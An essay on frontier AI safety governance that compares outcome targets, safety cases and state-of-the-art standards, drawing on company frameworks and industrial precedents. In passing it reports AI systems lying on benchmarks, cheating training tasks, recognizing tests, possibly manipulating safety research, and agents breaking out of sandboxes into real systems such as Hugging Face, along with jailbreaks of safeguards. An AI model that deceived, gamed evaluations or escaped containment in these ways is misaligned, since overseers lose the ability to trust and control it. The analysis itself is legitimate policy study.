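Defenders of outcome standards have two answers. The first is to commit beforehand to what would count as evidence. One of Anthropic's seven criteria required it to specify in advance the observations that would show the system was "operating within the accepted risk range". Under its 2026 framework, OpenAI writes down the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If staff expected to catch jailbreaks within hours and find from the logs that they took a week, the company has learned, without anyone being hurt, that its estimate was wrong.

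The second answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that it met the standard, even if no outsider had proved that the model was dangerous. OpenAI says it has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had.

These answers work well for the parts of the risk that a company can observe, such as how often attackers get through and how quickly staff respond. They work less well for the probability that a person who gets help goes on to mount an attack. No company can safely test this from start to finish, and in the example, changing this probability alone changed the required failure rate by a factor of 100. Making uncertainty count against the developer helps only if someone insists on strong evidence, which raises the question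 of who decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

### A target that a dangerous model can meet

Narrow outcome standards avoid the problem of observing the harm by measuring a substitute for it. The substitute can improve while the danger stays the same, and xAI's August 2025 framework is the clearest case. Besides the 1 in 20 limit on restricted questions, xAI set a limit for loss of control of a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether a model will state things it doesn't believe, so a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass.

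The Future of Life Institute found that neither number was tied to a specific threat scenario or safeguard. xAI mentioned safety training, instructions to the model, and filters on inputs and outputs. It didn't specify what would trigger these safeguards or how it would adjust them if the model missed a target.

Without a scenario, it is hard to say whether 1 in 20 is strict or lax. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 wordings would more likely than not succeed. Real refusals aren't independent, so the true chance could be much higher or lower. The average also doesn't show which questions the model answers. On a test with 200 restricted questions, a model could answer the nine that would most help an attacker, refuse the other 191, and pass. A developer could get the same score by training the model to recognize the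 style of the test.

One advantage of xAI's approach is that its staff will know if the company misses a target of 1 in 20, whereas it is hard to imagine a company announcing that it had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. xAI also planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks, but these wouldn't supply the missing link between its targets and real attacks. In the worked example, the target came from assumptions about attackers and their chances of success, so new evidence about either would change it. xAI gave no comparable reason for 1 in 20, so evidence about real attackers would give it no basis for choosing a different number.

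A drafter can reduce the problem by using both kinds of outcome. The developer starts from a scenario, derives a measurable target for each safeguard, and lets the broad outcome override the targets, so that a passing score doesn't permit release when other evidence points to danger. The developer can then use the targets for routine decisions, while the broad outcome guards against gaming. OpenAI's 2025 process had roughly this structure, although the company left the targets to be set later. But the approach works only if someone can explain why, say, a 1 in 1,000 failure rate among hired testers means that real attackers would rarely get through. The explanation has to cover whether the testers were as patient as a terrorist group would be, and whether one tester could have posted a working jailbreak for everyone else to use.

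## The case for requiring a reasoned argument that risk is low

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the idea behind requiring a reasoned argument that risk is low, which is that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

Supporters argue that writing a reasoned argument exposes problems that a list or a score can hide. The hypothetical company whose classifier blocks 99.4 percent of test prompts would have to address the universal jailbreak its testers found, because any competent reader would ask about it. An argument standard, like an outcome standard, can cover models that don't exist yet. It also leaves the argument to the people who know the model best.

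### A short safety case for the weapons example

The usual form for such an explanation is a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that the developer must not only present evidence but also argue that it supports the claim. Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with each claim above the arguments and evidence that support it.

Suppose the company with the classifier wants to release its model. It begins by claiming that offering the model through its app for the next six months, with the current safeguards, will not significantly raise the chance that someone with basic technical training carries out a biological attack. This claim is precise enough to be shown wrong. It does not cover publishing the weights or attacks by a team of experienced virologists.

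The company then divides the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true. An attacker could get help through the app, from a stolen copy of the model, or through the account of a trusted customer whom the company has exempted from the classifier. (The evidence in the table is invented.)

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users can't get sustained help | Staff closed 47 of 50 staged attackers' accounts within six hours | An attacker needs several days of help | Attackers could spread their questions over many accounts |
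| Thieves can't get the weights | Hired intruders failed to copy them in two months | Likely thieves are no more skilled than the intruders | An employee could copy them |
| Trusted customers won't pass on help | The company checks identities and logs every session | Someone reads the logs | A thief could take over a customer's account |

The argument also depends on the sub-claim that no fourth route exists, which is easy to forget and hard to prove. The company can support it only by showing how thoroughly its staff and outside experts looked for one.

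In the first row, a universal jailbreak gets through the classifier, so the argument has to depend on speed. It says that an attacker will fail because they get only six hours of help and a weapon takes days of help. But staff missed three of the fifty staged attackers. If 100 people a year made a serious attempt with a working jailbreak, we would expect about six to go unnoticed. That failure rate is 60 times the 1 in 1,000 that the worked example allowed.

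The company could respond by linking accounts that share payment details and then staging the attacks again. If too many attackers still got through, it could limit both the claim and the release to customers it has vetted. The assumptions also have to remain true after release. If staff learned from the logs that two hours of help were enough, the argument would no longer hold, even though every safeguard was working as designed.

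### From Piper Alpha to the Nimrod

The British nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The method became much better known after July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that government inspections had been too superficial to reveal weaknesses in how the operator managed safety. He recommended that each operator submit a safety case to the regulator. Under the regulations that followed in 1992, an operator could not run a platform until the regulator had accepted its case.

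The best-known failure of the method was in military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed the year before, but the people who prepared it had missed this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the Nimrod accident, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had generally assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left roughly 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the sign-off without checking the work properly. The safety case did not prevent the accident, even though an outside body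 had looked at it.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted the argument standard for its industry-wide recommendations in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said it couldn't yet specify in any detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It therefore recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that certain harms won't become significantly more likely. The policy treats known kinds of weapons separately from new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

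| | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Novel chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model could help | People with basic technical training | More capable attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing |
| What the argument will probably need | Safeguards that are hard to jailbreak reliably and for long; precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights | Safeguards that even well-resourced, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably; much stronger security |
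| What Anthropic plans for itself | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection and response |

The running example belongs in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, the developer must make much the same argument about a more capable attacker. Anthropic names safeguards in both columns as predictions of what a convincing argument will contain, rather than as requirements. For novel weapons, it expects the argument to include security at roughly SL4, the second highest of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, and adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers.

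These are recommendations, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. It expects to meet its own standard continuously for non-novel weapons, without guaranteeing it, but its plan for novel weapons doesn't say this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a review in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz infers that where Anthropic doesn't say it expects to meet the standard, it presumably doesn't expect to. If he is right, Anthropic may not be able to make the argument about the worst weapons that it asks the industry to make.

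Anthropic asks for a stronger argument as the danger grows. At first, a developer worried about sabotage by its own AI systems may need only a simple case that they aren't capable of it. Later it would also need evidence about how it monitors the systems and whether they are inclined to deceive. Once AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment, Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence, because the systems might have manipulated the results. That concern would be hard to write into a list of safeguards.

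### Safety cases before training at OpenAI

In its September 2026 proposal, OpenAI asked for an argument much earlier in a model's life, saying developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment.

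A case would have to cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. OpenAI suggests fairly specific measures for each. Developers should repair training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and block a run if the model recognizes that it is being tested more often than a set limit allows. They should keep attacking their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

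In practice, OpenAI's requirement for a reasoned argument comes with a long list of measures. That is reasonable as long as the argument must also cover dangers the list omits. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Mowshowitz thought the full set of measures would be a great improvement on current practice. But he worried about relying on a list, and doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

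By November OpenAI had tied safety cases to its computing systems. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The article also describes Control Room, a service that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it is less certain that the model will behave well. As employees and then customers get access, it relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls built into the product. An argument that risk is low may therefore hold at one stage and fail at the next. For example, a model's good behavior in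 a sealed sandbox doesn't show what it will do when it can email people outside. At each stage OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient", a word that critics found too vague in its 2025 framework.

### Starting before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. The researchers justify using safety cases by citing the method's record in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the AI version leaves out what those industries do.

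The largest omission is the work before and after final testing. An aerospace company maintains a safety case from the start of design until it retires the aircraft. It considers the aircraft safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout, not only because the test flights went well. In the AI papers that Feakins and colleagues reviewed, the developer mostly tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming, and argues that it may release the model.

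In the weapons example, the company could have considered removing the most dangerous biology from the training data, but a case that begins with the finished model comes too late for that. Feakins and colleagues would also have managers weigh the risks before building a new design, such as one that performs better but whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. OpenAI's September proposal answers part of this criticism by starting the case during training, though many of the most important choices come earlier.

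Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments. One published template claims that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no reasoning to connect the evidence to the claim. Other researchers implied that arguments about a developer's organization and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, since people understand the most capable systems least and so depend more on a careful organization around them.

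If they are right, a safety case from OpenAI would have to answer the criticisms of David Robinson, who worked there on safety transparency and resigned in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) reports his view that the company fixes safety problems only as they emerge. He also wrote that AI laboratories work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear engineering or aviation.

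If a company writes its safety case in the last weeks before a launch, these points weaken any appeal it makes to the record of other industries. They don't establish that a more traditional safety case would work for AI. An aerospace engineer can usually say how a turbine blade might break, while AI developers often discover what a model can do by testing it.

### Arguing for a decision already made

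People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The Nimrod's safety case is a clear example. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similarly objected that safety cases for AI have bad "epistemic effects", as quoted by Feakins and colleagues, and argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence of risk throughout development. They use "paper safety", a term from older debates in the field, for a case that merely confirms a decision, and warn that AI developers could produce such cases unintentionally.

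As a remedy, OpenAI's guidelines call for a second person to write a dissent after a team writes its case. That person looks for holes in the case and assesses the risk independently, and the team has to respond. Bu reports that the case then goes to the chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

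This is probably better than asking authors to be open-minded. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026) that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that freedom to raise concerns is "itself an essential safety mechanism". According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had fired no one for raising safety concerns. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the next employee who has to write a dissent may well soften it.

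Another remedy is to have a separate team argue that the system is dangerous. An earlier paper on safety cases, led by Clymer, proposed reviewing such a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But a ministry could have good reasons not to replace safety cases with risk cases and still benefit from reading both, so this history is weak evidence against using them together.

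### Who decides that an argument is strong

Anthropic concedes that leaving the method open creates a problem, because one actor's view of good risk assessment and mitigation "may be very different from another's". Mowshowitz thinks this problem nearly defeats the approach. He argues that "the central principle is trust", since Anthropic promises to make a good argument, decides what a good argument is, and can change the policy whenever it likes. He also argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always produce a safety case that it finds convincing. He thinks the old safety levels were valuable to outsiders because Anthropic would have to keep its promises even if they became burdensome, or admit that it hadn't.

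He is right about the arrangement Anthropic adopted, but the problem is mostly who judges the argument. After Piper Alpha, British oil companies wrote their own safety cases but couldn't approve them. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI has hired four outside assessors, whose first reviews are meant to complement its safety cases.

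Publishing the argument helps a little even if nobody is appointed to judge it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months that sets out its reasoning about risk, with some redactions. Outsiders can question specific claims, whereas they can do little with a bare statement that a company considers the risk acceptable. If a company claims that it closes attackers' accounts within six hours, for example, they can ask how many staged attacks it ran and what happened to the ones it missed.

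A standard for how strong the argument must be could also develop case by case. Anthropic hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time, and the paper led by Clymer suggested turning good safety arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case should keep changing with the system and its setting. But if reviewers are to treat companies consistently, some fixed standards are difficult to avoid. If a reviewer accepts detection within six hours as strong evidence from one company, it would be hard to reject the same result from the next. Companies would soon start designing to meet the six-hour limit, and the reviewer would in effect have set an outcome standard.

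## The case for tying the standard to the state of the art

A reviewer who has to decide whether six hours is fast enough to catch an attacker will probably ask how fast other companies are. A comparative standard makes this comparison explicit by requiring the developer to do as well as the best companies in its field, or as well as most of them.

Lawmakers like tying the standard to the state of the art because they write laws slowly, and a list of safeguards may be out of date before it takes effect. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by using deliberately broad wording such as "state of the art", according to *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI) from the Berlin think tank interface. As engineers invent better safeguards, companies' duties grow without another vote in parliament. A company also can't easily call a requirement impossible when a competitor already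 meets it.

Much depends on which practice the developer has to match. Lawyers in other fields have found large differences between "state of the art", "best practice" and "industry standard", though people often use the terms interchangeably.

### Three levels in the Kalkar decision

In the 1970s a farmer near Kalkar, Germany, sued to stop the building of a fast breeder nuclear reactor. German law allowed a licence only if the builder took the precautions required by "the state of science and technology". An administrative court questioned whether parliament had left too much for others to decide, and referred the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the law in August 1978. The court reasoned that open wording protects people better than a fixed rule, because a fixed rule would hold safety at the level engineers had reached when parliament wrote it.

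The court also explained how three phrases in German statutes differ:

- Generally accepted rules of technology: officials only need to find out what most practitioners consider right. This is fairly easy, but the law always lags behind the best engineering.
- State of the art: officials can require a measure before most of the industry has accepted it or proved it in use. They therefore have to take sides when engineers disagree about what is necessary and feasible.
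- State of science and technology: the builder must take whatever precautions the latest science considers necessary. If nobody can build them yet, officials must refuse the licence.

In the hypothetical case, a universal jailbreak defeated the company's classifier after three weeks. The company still follows generally accepted practice if most leading developers use a classifier about as good. It falls short of the state of the art if a single rival has one that lasts for months. If scientists concluded that even the rival's classifier would fail to stop a terrorist group, neither company could release its model under the "state of science and technology" standard.

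"State of the art" is therefore the middle level, although companies often use it as if it were the highest. Even the highest level doesn't require zero risk. The court accepted that citizens have to live with dangers remote enough to disregard as a matter of practical reason, because otherwise the state could license hardly any technology.

### A tug without a radio

An American case shows why a company can't always defend itself by saying that its competitors do the same. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have led them to take shelter.

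The trial judge thought that nearly all such tugs carried radios. On appeal in 1932, Judge Learned Hand thought that only one line had equipped its tugs with radios, but he still held the owner of the tugs in this case liable. He wrote that an industry's custom is often a fair measure of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

Hand asked little of the owner, since a radio receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and one competitor already supplied them. His ruling, four years after the barges sank, moved the standard from common practice to something like the state of the art, but it did not blame the owner for lacking anything that had yet to be invented.

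European pollution law sets the level in advance and in writing. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, large plants such as refineries must meet limits based on the "best available techniques". A technique is available if the industry could use it on economically and technically viable terms, so a laboratory prototype doesn't count. A bureau in Seville gathers data from companies, governments and environmental groups and compiles a reference document for each industry. The European Commission then adopts conclusions that include ranges of emissions, and national authorities normally have to bring plants' permits into line within four years. Operators can usually choose their own technique, so the limits are an outcome standard derived from comparing plants.

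This gives companies and officials something definite to consult, but the process is slow. The directive's drafters aimed to revise each document every eight years. An AI standard that was eight years old in late 2026 would predate all of OpenAI's GPT models except the first.

### What the AI clauses require

The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces the part of the AI Act that covers the most capable models. That part uses "state of the art" to describe how developers must test those models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can use to show compliance, takes the idea further. Its safety chapter lists Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and six other experts. The table compares the Act and the Code with California's law, the commitments sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Appendix A of the policy Anthropic adopted in February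 2026.

| Clause | Key words | Whom the developer has to match |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate models with "tools reflecting the state of the art" | The front of the field, in testing |
| EU Code of Practice | Often adopt "at least the state of the art" | The front of the field, in risk management generally |
| California's SB 53 | Describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" and published standards | Whatever the industry agrees on |
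| Seoul commitments | "Implement current best practices" | Unspecified, with examples such as red-teaming |
| Anthropic, Appendix A | "Meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture" of competitors | Rivals with strong safeguards, under certain conditions |

The EU Code comes closest to the German court's middle level. Its glossary defines best practices as the methods that developers of the models it covers accept as working best, and places the state of the art beyond them. A developer may use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the developer shows that another approach provides equal or better safety more efficiently, the Code treats that approach as an advance in the state of the art. The hypothetical company that served forty vaccine laboratories without a classifier might therefore comply.

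To keep frameworks current, the Code also requires developers to reassess them at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be such a reason, even if another company made that model.

Developers can also save work by comparing a new model with one that has already been through the process. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they need not publish summaries of their safety documents for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a similar exemption from independent outside evaluation. These exemptions are sensible for a minor update, but it would be a mistake to extend them to any model that is merely no worse than what rivals sell, because the comparison is only as reliable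 as the earlier finding that the reference model was safe.

The Code may require less in practice than its wording suggests. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from an Oxford research group, compared a draft of the Code with companies' documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This suggests that the drafters based much of the Code on common practice rather than the most advanced practice, though companies don't always do what their documents describe. The Code also requires developers to write a state-of-the-art framework. METR (2025) published a template to help them, but warned that it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

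California's wording is closer to generally accepted practice, since a measure that only one company uses is not a consensus. The developer must describe how it approaches such practices and then follow that description. OpenAI responded in its 2026 governance framework that its approach is informed by two published standards, ISO 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, and draws on "industry best practices", which it did not list in that passage. That statement would be hard to use to show that OpenAI should have installed a particular safeguard.

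### Three developers, two readings

Suppose developers A, B and C all sell models that cross the biological-weapons threshold. A regulator measures their protection by how many hours expert testers need to find a universal jailbreak. In the first year, A's safeguards last 100 hours, and B's and C's last 40. In the second year, A's researchers invent a method that lasts 300 hours but needs more computing power.

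Each year the regulator sets the requirement for the following year. If it bases the requirement on the best anyone has shown, it uses the highest figure. If it bases the requirement on common practice, it uses the highest level that at least two of the three reach.

| Year | Best shown: hours for A, B, C | Next year's requirement | Common practice: hours for A, B, C | Next year's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
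| 1 | 100, 40, 40 | 100 | 100, 40, 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 300, 100, 100 | 300 | 40, 40, 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 300, 300, 300 | 300 | 40, 40, 40 | 40 |

Under best shown, A can introduce its new method because its rivals will soon have to take on the same burden. Under common practice, A would carry that burden alone, so it leaves the method unused. It also relaxes its existing safeguards to 40 hours because they annoy legitimate biologists. All three companies comply in every year of both versions. If B and C later let their safeguards slip to 20 hours, the common-practice requirement would fall too.

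The better result depends on A being willing to show what it can do. Once A demonstrates 300 hours, it has to keep providing 300 hours, so if that is expensive, it may choose not to run the test. The regulator also has to base the requirement on the best result ever shown, since otherwise A could lower the requirement by withdrawing the method.

B might object that A's safeguards last longer only because A sells to a few vetted laboratories, while B has a public app. That could be true, and pollution law's concept of an "available" technique exists partly for such cases. But B has an incentive to call any expensive safeguard unavailable, so someone has to examine B's costs and products in detail. That removes some of the simplicity that made the comparison attractive.

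### When a rival does less

Some companies' frameworks also let them compare themselves with a less careful rival. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements for a type of capability if it could "rigorously confirm" that another developer had released a model with High or Critical capability of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and acknowledge it publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

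The case for such a clause is that safeguards have drawbacks and prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A classifier that blocks a student's question about viruses still leaves the student worse off when a terrorist can use another model. Anthropic made the related argument for its 2026 rewrite that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the latest models.

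This is marginal-risk reasoning, which counts only the risk a model adds to what other models and tools already create. In the earlier example, 100 people a year made a serious attempt to get a model's help, and without safeguards we would expect 0.1 attacks a year. Suppose C releases a model with no working safeguards and all 100 people can use it. If A then drops most of its safeguards, the expected number of attacks stays near 0.1, because the attackers could already get the help they needed from C's model. A can honestly say that it has not meaningfully increased the overall risk, even though that risk is a thousand times the 0.0001 attacks a year that the developer in the example would tolerate.

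The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer doesn't help much here, since almost any safeguard is better than C's. B can then reason the same way as A. If C later repairs its model, attackers will turn to A and B, and OpenAI's clause doesn't specify when a company in that position must restore its original safeguards.

The calculation also holds only if the models are interchangeable. If A's model is better at biology, or if some attackers would never have heard of C, weakening A's safeguards adds risk. OpenAI would have to show that the models are interchangeable before using the clause, which would require knowing a good deal about a competitor's model. The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because it lets outsiders challenge the estimate.

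Under OpenAI's framework, safety advisers consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI doesn't attach the competitor clause's conditions to this step, so a rival's careless release could also influence the decision here, without OpenAI announcing that it had changed its requirements.

The Frontier Model Forum found competitor clauses or marginal-risk reasoning in the frameworks of all six of its members. Google noted that its adoption of its protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's previous policy had a competitor clause much like OpenAI's, with a promise to stay more conservative than the competitor and to press for regulation. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they assess how much risk a model adds beyond existing tools. A rival's release can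 then make a new model look less dangerous from the start, so that the company never has to consider stronger safeguards.

Small additions to risk can also accumulate, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000, and every developer may release a model that raises the current chance by up to 10%. After ten releases at that limit, the chance is about 2.6 in 1,000 (1.1^10 ≈ 2.59). After twenty, it is nearly 7 in 1,000, though no developer has exceeded its limit.

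### Anthropic's conditions for matching competitors

Anthropic's Appendix A mostly works in the other direction, committing the company to do more when its rivals are careful or far behind. Its strongest promises concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

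These promises do not cover the situation Anthropic said it was worried about, a close race in which some developers are careless. The promise to match the others no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic also makes a weaker promise that covers other models. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match the result, though it will not necessarily delay anything. This is close to Hand's reasoning about the radio, since in both cases the device is new, affordable and already in use. The weaker promise would apply to the company with the broken classifier, but the promises to delay might not, because a model can be dangerous in biology long before it can automate research.

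Anthropic later clarified that it could also pause in other circumstances, and wrote in the July 2026 version that it "would strongly consider" doing so. It also made reasoning from marginal risk more visible. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on such reasoning to proceed, it must publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both explicitly approve the report.

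The change from earlier versions is smaller than it may look. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The old policy made a fixed promise with an exception that readers could easily overlook, whereas most of what the new policy promises is conditional.

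### When nobody's best is enough

A developer can match the best safeguards in the world and still release a model that is too dangerous, if nobody knows how to make it safe. This may happen more often in AI than in older industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world "remains limited". A regulator who tells one AI developer to copy another may therefore be spreading a safeguard that nobody has shown to work, whereas a pollution regulator can measure the best refinery's emissions.

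In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Before July, each company could have compared itself with the other and concluded that its own precautions were normal for a leading developer. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model.

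By November OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and that the responsible approach was to train the most advanced models without live internet access. A competitor bound to match the state of the art would now have to consider doing the same, so the standard rose, but it did so because the old practice had failed in public. If the failure involved a biological weapon, thousands of people could die before the standard rose.

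The highest of the German court's levels avoids this problem because what engineers can currently build doesn't limit what the law requires. Drafters of AI commitments can get a similar effect by also requiring that the remaining risk be acceptable. Under the EU Code of Practice, developers must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If they aren't, developers must add safeguards and assess the risks again, even if they already have the best safeguards on the market. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments likewise promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

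When a drafter adds an outcome standard or safety case, the comparison with other developers becomes a minimum, which is probably its best use. A developer fails the comparison if it ignores a cheap safeguard its rivals have adopted, while the outcome standard or safety case covers dangers that no one has solved. But adding that requirement brings back the difficult judgment about acceptable risk that the comparison was supposed to avoid.

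### Who writes down the state of the art

AI does not yet have an equivalent of the bureau in Seville. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which introduces a memo by researchers from several institutions, points out that neither the AI Act nor the Code explains what makes a practice state of the art, who must help decide, or how to settle competing claims. One of the memo's authors, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair of a group that drafted the Code.

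In late 2026 several bodies were doing parts of the work:

- The Frontier Model Forum publishes surveys of what its members do. It has suggested that developers could promise to be at least as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough about their safeguards for others to check, which sounds closer to common practice than to best shown.
- The European Commission (2025) describes the Code's safety chapter as setting out "concrete state-of-the-art practices". Developers can rely on the Code until Europe adopts a formal technical standard. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, works on applying it consistently.
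- Standards bodies have produced ISO 42001 and the US AI Risk Management Framework, both of which describe how to organize risk management. Neither tells a developer how long its safeguards should withstand a jailbreaker.
- The US government has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company proposed strengthening it as the main federal institution for the safety of the most advanced models.
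- More than 100 organizations, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia initiated after the Hugging Face break-in. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, says they plan to develop joint protective standards for AI agents.

Industry bodies know most about what is feasible, but their members would have to meet whatever standard they wrote, which gives them a reason to present average practice as the state of the art. A government institute has less of a conflict of interest, but it depends on developers for much of its information and may lack staff who can tell whether one developer's safeguards really couldn't work as well as another's.

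The Future Society argues for treating the state of the art as a process that a broad community of experts keeps advancing. This suits a field where a fixed reference document would soon be out of date. But when a developer has a model ready to launch and claims that its safeguards are as good as anyone's, someone still has to decide whether that is true.

A faster version of the Seville approach might publish only results, such as the longest time any comparable product has withstood expert testers, update them every few months, and leave the choice of technique to developers. But developers would have to submit their best results as well as their adequate ones, and A has already shown why a company might prefer to keep its best result private.

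## What other regulated industries learned about prescriptive and performance-based rules

Long before AI developers did, regulators of buildings, cars, food and nuclear power had to choose between rules that name measures, usually called prescriptive, and rules that name results, usually called performance-based. Performance-based rules are at least as old as Hammurabi's Code, which required a shipbuilder to make the ship tight but let him decide how. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), an article about a workshop for researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies, mentions the Code and warns that researchers have done relatively little to study how such rules work in practice. The older industries can therefore offer AI a useful theory and some instructive cases, but not much systematic evidence.

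### When to settle the details in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treated the choice between the two as a question of when officials should decide what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because officials set it before anyone drives, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides afterward what speed was reasonable. By this definition, xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions is a rule, although it names a result, and OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is a standard.

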